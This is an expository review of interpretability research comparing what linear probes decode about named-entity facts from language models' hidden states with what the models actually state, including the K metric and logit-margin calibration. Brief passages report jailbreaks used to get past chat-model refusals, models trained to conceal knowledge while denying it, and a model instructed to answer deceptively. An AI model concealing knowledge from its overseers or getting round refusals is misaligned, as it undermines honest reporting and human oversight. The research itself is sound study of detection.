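# The gap between what probes recover about named entities and what language models say about them

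## How a fact about a person, place or company is stored, decoded and stated

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Training on very large collections of writing leaves a great deal of information about people, places and organisations in the network. Researchers can look for that information in the model's answers or in the numbers the network computes while producing them. The two sometimes disagree, and a good deal of recent research tries to measure and explain the disagreement.

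In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, and the researchers also counted "Volvo" as correct. But "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. It gave "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers then fed each candidate answer back into the model with the question, recorded the network's internal state, and passed that state to a small classifier they had trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465, "Volvo" second, and "BMW" fifth out of six.

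This single example is weak evidence. With two correct answers among six candidates, a random ordering would put both on top one time in fifteen. The classifier also scored its top candidate, "Volvo Buses", below one half, so it ranked the correct answers first but had low confidence that "Volvo Buses" was correct.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, computes a further change to the vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) uses Llama 3 8B to estimate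 economic statistics. This model has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so an answer can never be more probable than its first token.

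Most of this research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). If the subject is a named person, place, organisation or product, the triple is an entity fact. The format leaves out a lot, such as facts involving several parties, but it makes scoring easy because a researcher can compare the model's answer with one known value.

Researchers have not settled how the network stores such triples. On one common account, the MLPs work as a lookup table keyed by the subject. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this account with the name "Miles Davis". As the name passes through the layers, its hidden state picks up facts such as that he plays the trumpet and that he was born in Alton, Illinois. By about halfway through the network, the state contains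 what the model needs to complete a sentence about him. Researchers usually read this state at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the subject's vector is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute, and that the MLP only selects the requested attribute. They prove that a one-layer network can store facts this way with vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. To test whether ordinary training reaches the same solution, they trained small networks on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects, then froze the MLP and wrote new facts into the subject vectors. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions without retraining, which it could not have done if the MLP had been a table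 of the old facts. When they made the vectors too short for the number of facts, most errors returned a different attribute of the right subject, as if a question about someone's birthplace had returned their occupation.

The evidence for full-sized models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues could read attributes of people, companies and buildings from the last token of the name in five pretrained models. The best results came from roughly 50 to 80 percent of the way through the layers. These results are correlational, so they do not establish that the larger models use the same selection mechanism.

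### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts a property from hidden states. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the hidden states of the Llama 2 models, and their procedure is typical. They ran each place name through the model (39,585 names in their world dataset) and saved the hidden state at the last token of the name, at every layer. Taking one layer at a time, they stacked these vectors into a matrix with one row per place and put the known latitudes and longitudes into a second matrix. On a training portion of the places they then fitted a linear map from the first matrix to the second by ridge regression:

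$$
\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y
$$

Here $A$ is an $n \times d$ matrix whose rows are the hidden states of the $n$ entities. $Y$ contains the known values, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a single quantity such as a year of death. $W$ is the matrix of weights, and $\hat{W}$ is the value of $W$ that minimises the expression. The first term measures how far the predictions $AW$ are from the known values, the second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is the identity matrix and $\top$ marks a transpose. For a new entity with hidden state $h$, written as a row, the prediction is $h\hat{W}$.

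Without the penalty, the probe could memorise much of the training data, because it has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each predicted quantity in the Llama 2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training entity's value from a fit to all the others. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression replaces ridge regression. The classifier in the Volvo example used logistic regression, but its input was the state for a question and answer together, not for the entity's name alone.

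A probe's good fit on its training entities proves very little, so researchers test it on held-out entities. The usual justification is that facts about different entities are independent. In the example from *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help you predict where John Donne was born. If a probe that was not trained on Donne still gets his birthplace right, the information presumably came from the language model.

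For many properties, a probe can do well on unseen entities even if the hidden states don't encode the property itself. Suppose they encode only which country a place is in. A probe could learn each country's average position from its training labels and put every unseen town at the centre of the right country. It would score quite well, even though the coordinates came from the labels and the model supplied only the country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole countries at a time, and found that the predictions got worse but stayed clearly better than chance. Buckmann and colleagues similarly kept all the counties of a US state on the same side of the split. A fact counts as decodable if a probe can predict it for entities outside its training set, but how strongly this shows that the model encodes the fact depends on how the researchers split the data.

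The input text also affects what a probe's success shows. Buckmann and colleagues mostly gave the model the start of a sentence about the statistic they wanted, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The hidden state at the end of that text may already include the model's first steps towards an answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. A probe that succeeds there has found information that the name alone activates.

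### From the subject to the value

Ridge regression suits numbers. For relations whose values are words, such as which instrument a musician plays, Hernandez and colleagues use a linear relational embedding, or LRE. Each relation $r$ has its own map:

$$
\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r
$$

The input $s$ is the subject's hidden state at an intermediate layer, read at the last token of the name. The matrix $W_r$ and the constant vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of the relation. The number $\beta$, fixed once per model, corrects for $W_r$'s tendency to underestimate the size of changes. The result approximates the last-layer hidden state from which the model would produce the value, so the model's output matrix can turn it into a word. For "plays the instrument", the map should take the state for Miles Davis to "trumpet" and the state for the tuba player Carol Jantsch to "tuba".

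An LRE is derived from the model's own computation rather than fitted to a list of correct answers, as a probe is. For each of eight example sentences for a relation, Hernandez and colleagues computed how the final hidden state would respond to a small change in the subject's state. The average of these responses (Jacobians) gives $W_r$, and $b_r$ is the average of what remains of the final state after subtracting $W_r s$. Because the LRE is a linear approximation to the model's computation, it is less able than a trained probe to learn the task by itself.

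The tests covered 47 relations and used only facts that the model stated correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the LRE reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. It did badly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its output more than 6 percent of the time.

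Hernandez and colleagues also applied LREs to cases where the output was wrong. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then left the same sentence unfinished a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, all about facts the model otherwise got right, the true value was the model's top prediction 2 percent of the time. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true value first 54 percent of the time.

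### Decodable and expressed

A fact counts as expressed if the model states it in its text output when asked. Crossing this with decodability gives four combinations.

| | Expressed | Not expressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | Relations such as "plays the instrument", where a linear map reproduces the model's correct answers | The capital of England after the "Oslo" prompt; the maker of the Volvo B58 |
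| **Not decodable** | Chief executives of companies in GPT-J, which the model names but no linear map recovers | Facts that neither the output nor a probe reveals |

A fact's place in the table depends on the model, the prompt and the probe. For example, the fact about England's capital moves one cell to the left when the bait is removed. The line between expressed and not expressed can also be unclear. At a probability of 0.012, "Volvo" should appear about a dozen times in 1,000 answers, and whether that counts as stating the manufacturer is a matter of convention. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem because they define hidden knowledge by how well internal and output-based scores rank the candidate answers. The bottom right cell is the hardest to interpret because a low probe score can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to find it, as the review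 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

### Why a model may not state a fact

The fact may be absent because the training text never contained it or the network did not retain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare this to an empty shelf. They call a fact a lost key if the model has stored it but does not recall it in response to a particular question. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) and still fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. To tell the two apart, Calderon and colleagues use prompts rather than probes. They give the model the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the value, or the same passage ending in a direct question. If more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct, they count the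 fact as stored.

A model may also suppress a fact, meaning that it has the fact available but refuses to state it because its training discourages answers of that kind. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked chat models for things like the average IQ of a country, which the models usually refuse to give, and obtained answers with jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Probes on the neutral sentence could often predict those answers. The probes were predicting the model's answers rather than the truth, and many of these attributes have no reliable true value.

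Trainers can also deliberately make a model conceal information, by training it to use the information while denying that it has it. Researchers build such secret-keeping models to test detection methods, including activation verbalisers, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a verbaliser can develop the same gap it is supposed to uncover. A hidden concept remained decodable from the activations of a fine-tuned verbaliser even when the verbaliser failed to name it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use "concealed" more broadly, for any case where a linear probe can read something that the model's output fails to pick up, with or without such training.

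A probe can return the same high score for a fact that the model does not recall, one that it suppresses and one that it conceals, so distinguishing these cases requires other evidence. Rephrasing the question may bring out a fact that the model failed to recall, and a jailbreak may bring out a suppressed one. The best sign of a concealed fact may be behaviour that depends on information the model denies having.

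### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can decode a fact that the model does not know in any ordinary sense, because the probe can supply part of the answer itself, as in the country example. Probes that sort answers into right and wrong have a related weakness. As Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, a model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Being able to decode information from a model's hidden states also doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of probing. The paper reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property from the hidden states and the model's performance on its original task did not necessarily fall by much. Information can remain from earlier processing even if later parts of the network don't use it.

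Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features that align with a probe overlap with those that drive the model's answer. They applied a probe for the truth of factual statements to Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a limited number of learned features, they ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random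 features flipped 1 percent. The probe therefore picked up some of what drives the answer, but most of its top features had little effect on it. This is one probe on one model, and the proportions may well differ for entity facts.

Showing that a model uses a fact therefore requires an intervention. Hernandez and colleagues did this by inverting their linear map. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they computed the change in his hidden state that the LRE would map to the difference between the two final states, $\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$, where $o$ is the final state for "trumpet" and $o'$ is the final state for "guitar", taken from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. They then added $\Delta s$ to the hidden state and let the model continue. On the relations they selected for comparison, this edit changed the output about as reliably as replacing the subject's whole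 hidden state with that of a subject that has the target value.

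## Scoring answers from inside and outside the model

To find out how common cases like the Volvo B58 are, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a score, so that the same definition applies to both hidden states and output. A score is any function that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number. The better it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, the more the model knows under that score. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, while internal scores can also use the hidden states.

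### K and K*

Take a question $q$ about one fact, and sort the plausible answers into a set $A$ of correct ones and a set $B$ of incorrect ones. For a score $S$, the measure K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$
K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\left[\,S(q,a) > S(q,b)\,\right]
$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The K of a fact is the average of $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question, although the experiments used one phrasing per relation. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K equals 1, meaning that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0 otherwise.

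K resembles the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Researchers usually compute the AUC over a whole dataset, so a score can raise it by being higher on easy questions, where a larger share of answers are correct. K compares only answers to the same question, so a signal about the question alone cannot raise it.

The full definition also requires every plausible answer to outscore every implausible one, such as "Hello" in reply to a question about a bus. If a score fails this check, K is zero. Gekhman and colleagues expect any reasonable score to pass and leave the check out of their main definition.

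A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score $T$ beats the best external score by more than a margin $\Delta$:

$$
\overline{K}(T) \; > \; \max_{S\ \text{external}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta
$$

The bars denote averages over a set of facts. Gekhman and colleagues split each test set into 50 groups of questions and required the difference to pass a paired t-test at the 5 percent level, rather than fixing $\Delta$ in advance.

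One good internal score is enough to show that the hidden states contain the information. Showing that the output lacks it is much harder, because the definition covers every possible external score and the researchers report three. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly. A better external score could shrink the gap, and Villuri and colleagues report that the logit margin between YES and NO nearly matches their probe once models reach 8 billion parameters.

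### Three external scores and a probe

The simplest external score is the probability that the model generates the answer. Longer answers have more factors in the product, so the study also uses a length-normalised form:

$$
P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}), \qquad P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}
$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

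Neither quantity measures correctness directly, even in a model that is certain of the facts. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) analyzes this limiting case. When the model judges a given answer, its probability that the answer is correct approaches 0 or 1. Its generation probabilities still depend on which of the correct answers it tends to pick, and common strings get higher probabilities in many contexts. A model could be certain that "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct and still almost never generate the longer name.

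The third external score, P(True), avoids some of this. The researchers show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". P(True) is the probability of A, computed over those two letters alone. It counts as external because it uses only output probabilities, although the model is now judging an answer that someone else has supplied.

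The internal score is the probability that the candidate is correct, as estimated by the probe in the Volvo example. The researchers format the candidate as if the model had just generated it.

### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

The Volvo question has two correct and four incorrect candidates, which make eight pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
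|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When candidates are ranked by answer probability, "Volvo" scores above every incorrect candidate except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" ranks last and adds none. Length normalisation reverses one of these pairs by moving "BMW Group" above "Volvo". The published figures are consistent with taking the square root of the probability for "Volvo" and the cube root for "BMW Group". The cube root raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above the 0.110 for "Volvo".

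Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and a tie does not count as correct. "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". P(True) therefore gets five of the eight pairs right, while the probe gets all eight. The model gives four of the six candidates a probability above 0.9, including two wrong ones, so P(True) would be of little use here for judging a single answer.

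The choice of candidates strongly affects the result. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" on the list, all four scores would have been perfect. Gekhman and colleagues therefore drew the candidates from the model's own answers, which supplies wrong answers that the model is prone to give.

### How the study was built

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns triples from the public database Wikidata into questions. Gekhman and colleagues used four relations whose answers are hard to guess and have one level of detail: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Capitals are easier to guess because there are only about 200, and a birthplace can be given as a town or a country, which makes grading ambiguous. After filtering, each model had about 1,700 test questions. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3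 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, the setting at which samples follow the model's probabilities. For 64 percent of questions, the samples did not include the answer recorded in Wikidata, so the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

A second language model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, compared each candidate with the recorded answer by following a fixed series of steps. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts themselves and estimated its accuracy at over 99 percent. This figure somewhat overstates the model's reliability, because incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. When it called an answer correct, it was right 91 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the relation. Exact string matching would have missed 60 to 81 percent of the correct answers, mostly because they were worded differently.

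The probe's training set had 2,000 questions, 500 per relation, and excluded every test question. For the spouse relation, the researchers also ensured that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Otherwise, the same marriage could have appeared in both sets with the spouses' roles swapped.

The researchers trained the probe mostly on facts that the model appeared to have learned. If a probe is trained on all kinds of questions, most of the correct answers in its training data come from questions the model can answer, and most of the incorrect ones come from questions it cannot. The probe could then learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which would not help it choose between candidate answers. To avoid this, the researchers kept questions that the model answered correctly when it took the most probable token at each step. They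 paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a higher temperature. They trained one probe per layer and used a separate set of questions to pick the best layer.

### The gap between internal and external scores

The probe had a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best external score's. The gap was 14 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. These differences are relative, so the 40 percent average does not mean that 40 percent of the facts are hidden. On the Volvo question, for example, the probe's 8/8 is 60 percent higher than P(True)'s 5/8.

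P(True) was the best external score in every combination, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. The probe's lead over the two generation probabilities on Llama was considerably larger. Much of what the probe finds but Llama doesn't generate can therefore be recovered from Llama's own output, provided that someone proposes the right answer and asks whether it is correct. Comparing the probe with P(True) is more informative than comparing it with generation probabilities, because the probe and P(True) both start from an offered answer. The comparison with generation probabilities mixes the difference between hidden states and output with the difference between recognising an answer and producing it.

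### Answers that the model never produced

For about 9 percent of the questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but had not appeared in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues also report that 7.2 percent of the questions meet a stricter criterion: the samples contain no correct answer in any wording, the model assigns the recorded answer a probability below 0.01, and K* is 1. The Volvo question does not meet this criterion, because the samples included "Volvo".

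Luck cannot explain much of this. The labelled data for the spouse relation average roughly 200 candidates per question, so a random ordering would put a single correct answer first about once in 200 questions. The probe is also unlikely to be merely tracking the probability the model assigns to each answer. Its training could have taught it to do so, since the correct examples were the model's most probable answers and the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, but such a probe would rank an answer with almost no probability near the bottom.

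Neither percentage accounts for where P(True) ranked the answer. The model may be unable to generate some of these facts but still use them when it judges a proposed answer.

The researchers then tested whether the probe could improve the models' answers. They took the candidate that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples and compared its accuracy with that of each model's ordinary answer.

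| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

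Choosing answers by probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12 percent. Choosing by answer probability gave almost half that gain. When the researchers added the recorded answer to the candidates, the probe's relative gain rose to 52 percent. The additional 40 percent is unavailable in practice, because adding the correct answer requires already knowing it.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but the smallest accuracy gain from the probe, only 4 percent. K measures ordering across every pair, while choosing an answer depends only on the top-ranked candidate, so a probe can order most candidates well and still put a wrong one first. The baselines also differ, since the K gap compares the probe with P(True) and the accuracy gain compares it with ordinary answering. A large K gap is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a model could get right with better answer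 selection.

Perfect selection would reach 44.3 percent, about twice the ordinary accuracy. It could not go higher because the samples for the other questions contained no correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues caution that some of the correct samples may be guesses. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* similarly finds, from output distributions alone, that correct answers often appear among the high-probability candidates when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure.

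### Why recognising an answer is easier than producing it

A model judging a proposed answer only has to choose between two tokens, whereas a model producing an answer has to generate the right string out of all those its vocabulary allows, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested how training affects these two abilities. They fine-tuned eight open models on text containing only statements of invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one.

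The models learned to judge the answers before they could supply them. At some points in training, their accuracy was well above chance when judging answers but close to zero when generating them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, accuracy at generating answers collapsed, while accuracy at judging them declined more slowly. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on a specialised domain. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed stable or rose slightly. The multiple-choice benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA, so this comparison is looser than the one with invented facts.

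Davidson and colleagues also found that after they replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models generated the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one. Accepting the right answer is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also rejects plausible wrong ones. K accounts for this because a scoring method gets no credit for rating a correct answer highly if it rates an incorrect one just as highly.

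An offered answer also gives the model information. Reading "Volvo Buses" may activate what the model has stored about that company's products, including the B58, even if reading "Volvo B58" does not lead it to the company. This is conjecture in the Volvo case, but Calderon and colleagues found a comparable asymmetry. Models did well on reversed questions, like the one about which band first played at the Boardwalk, when they could pick from a list, but did poorly when they had to generate the answer.

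Partial knowledge can also be enough to recognise an answer. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote various academic papers and found error rates above 98 percent for rarely cited ones. But GPT-4o could often pick the right author list from four options for papers whose authors it almost never recalled. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of these failures are retrieval failures. However, GPT-4o's score dropped when the wrong options were harder to tell apart from the right one, which suggests that it had partly been ruling out implausible lists, as someone who knows only a paper's field and period might do.

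The wrong candidates in Gekhman and colleagues' study are harder to rule out than typical multiple-choice options because the model generated them itself, and there are many more of them. Ranking a correct answer above all of them takes more than a vague sense of the topic. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer when the model never generated it. Those cases show that the hidden states distinguish the right answer once it is in the input, but not that they contain it when the model has read only the question, which is what a probe on the entity's name would test.

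### What the probe may be responding to

Several later studies question what correctness probes detect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states mostly did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so one model's states predict another's success well. On the factual questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own states did consistently better, by about 5 percent. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, followed the same overall pattern.

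This is a serious problem for probes that estimate whether a model will be right, but it applies only partly to K, because a question's difficulty is the same for all its candidate answers and cannot change their order. To see how much of the ranking depends on something specific to Gemma, one could train a probe on Llama's states for the same questions and candidates. If this probe ranked Gemma's candidates equally well, that could still be because both models have stored the fact.

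*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that wrong answers arising from strong associations in the training data can go through nearly the same internal steps as correct recall. "BMW" for "B58" is plausibly one such answer. The paper argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. If they reflected only that, a probe should have trouble with the wrong answers that a model prefers. The Volvo probe did not have this trouble with "BMW", and the significant K gaps make it unlikely that this result is due to chance. The two findings are compatible if hidden states do separate right answers from wrong ones, but unreliably, which would also fit the probe's modest success at choosing the top answer.

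A third possibility is that the probe picks up features of the answer's wording. Villuri and colleagues found that a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states when models generated their own answers. A similar effect is possible in Gekhman and colleagues' design, because the correct answers in the probe's training set exactly matched the Wikidata entry, as did the correct answers the researchers later added by hand. A probe could therefore score somewhat better by preferring names that look like database entries. The effect may well be small, because the incorrect candidates are mostly names of the same kind, but measuring it would require a classifier trained on the text alone.

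Gekhman and colleagues list further limits of their study. Their definition of knowledge does not account for related facts. A model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France might not rank France first as the country Paris is in. K* is sensitive to grading errors, since one wrong label can turn a 1 into a 0, so they treat K as their main measure. They also did not optimise the prompts, and better instructions might have produced more correct answers.

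### Larger and newer models

Generating, grading and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation, and Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 9 billion parameters. The closest tests on larger or newer models use other measures. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choices. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the gap generally shrank as models grew but was still 9.6 percent for Qwen3-32B. This supports the view that a gap remains at that size, but the test uses few options per question and a different kind of fact.

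Outsiders usually cannot read the hidden states of frontier models, so the evidence about these models is only behavioural. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the correct score half the time, accepted the correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept the right claim and reject the wrong one about 70 percent of the time, the product of the two rates. More reasoning did not close the gap between generation and judgement. The difference between recognising and producing answers therefore persists in much stronger models, though this result does not establish whether their hidden states contain more than their verdicts reveal.

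Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, come closer to the original question. They tested 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Each model read a few worked examples and then the question, without the answer in the input. The researchers then checked whether the first token of the correct answer was readable from the middle layers. In their main test, it counted as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. They read the states with the model's own output matrix, with a corrected version of that method, and with a trained probe that they compared against a control trained on random labels.

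All three methods could read the correct token in a substantial share of the cases where the model preferred another one. This suggests that offering the answer does not create the whole effect. However, the test is easier than K in one respect, because the correct token has to beat other answers from the dataset but not necessarily the wrong answer the model prefers. Ruscio and Thompson also point out that reasonable recognition tests give different results about which facts a model has available, so any count of hidden facts depends on the test.

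They then edited the final hidden state to give the correct first token as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. In most of the models, this ranked the correct token first in more than half of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because the model followed the right first token with the wrong words.

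## How much of the hidden knowledge the output probabilities already show

A probe can be more accurate than a model's stated answers without finding anything that the output lacks. The output probabilities may already separate right answers from wrong ones, with errors arising only when those probabilities are turned into an answer. The probe may instead be measuring how hard a question is, which another model's hidden states would also show. Or it may have learned the facts from its own training examples.

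### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues traced a correct judgement from the hidden states to the answer to find where it is lost. They gave small models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. This task tests logical verification rather than recall of entity facts, but it lets the researchers know the right verdict for certain. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a reversal from positive to negative.

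Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the models, answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. But a linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964. Every test used an argument pattern absent from the probe's training data, so the score did not come just from matching familiar patterns.

If a model must choose between two tokens, the choice depends on a single number, the logit margin:

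$$
m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = u^\top h
$$

Here $z$ stands for the raw output scores, $h$ is the final hidden state, and $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The model answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero. Anyone who can see the output scores can compute $m$ without any training.

Qwen3-0.6B's margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for altered ones, and it ranked them with an AUC of 0.887. But the model answered YES to every conclusion because the margin was always positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset.

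Changing the decision threshold fixed most of this. The researchers fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 of the 30 argument patterns and counted an answer as YES only if the margin exceeded it. Accuracy on the held-out patterns rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, so the fix requires no labels, only knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82 percent, while the ranking of trials by margin stayed largely the same.

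The offset also accounts for much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the margin's ranking changed much less. Training on human preferences does not seem to cause the offset, because Qwen3-0.6B already had a large one before that training.

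Villuri and colleagues conclude that a probe recovers only a little information that the output probabilities don't already show. The margin's AUC above chance is 83 percent of the probe's in the 0.6B model and 98 percent in the 8B model, where the full AUCs are 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe. The probe's advantage looks larger when measured by errors. In the 0.6B model, the margin misorders 11.3 percent of pairs of valid and altered conclusions, compared with 3.6 percent for the probe. In the 8B model, the figures are 2.0 and 1.1 percent. By either measure, most of the signal had reached the output, which comparing the probe with the model's YES-or-NO answers alone would have hidden.

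### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the probe and the margin together can show which of three conditions it is in.

| Condition | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealment | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
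| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that reads the existing states linearly |

The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated on the logic task. The gap between 0.887 and 0.964 reflects a small amount of concealment, meaning only that a probe can find information in the final state that is missing from the direction the output matrix reads.

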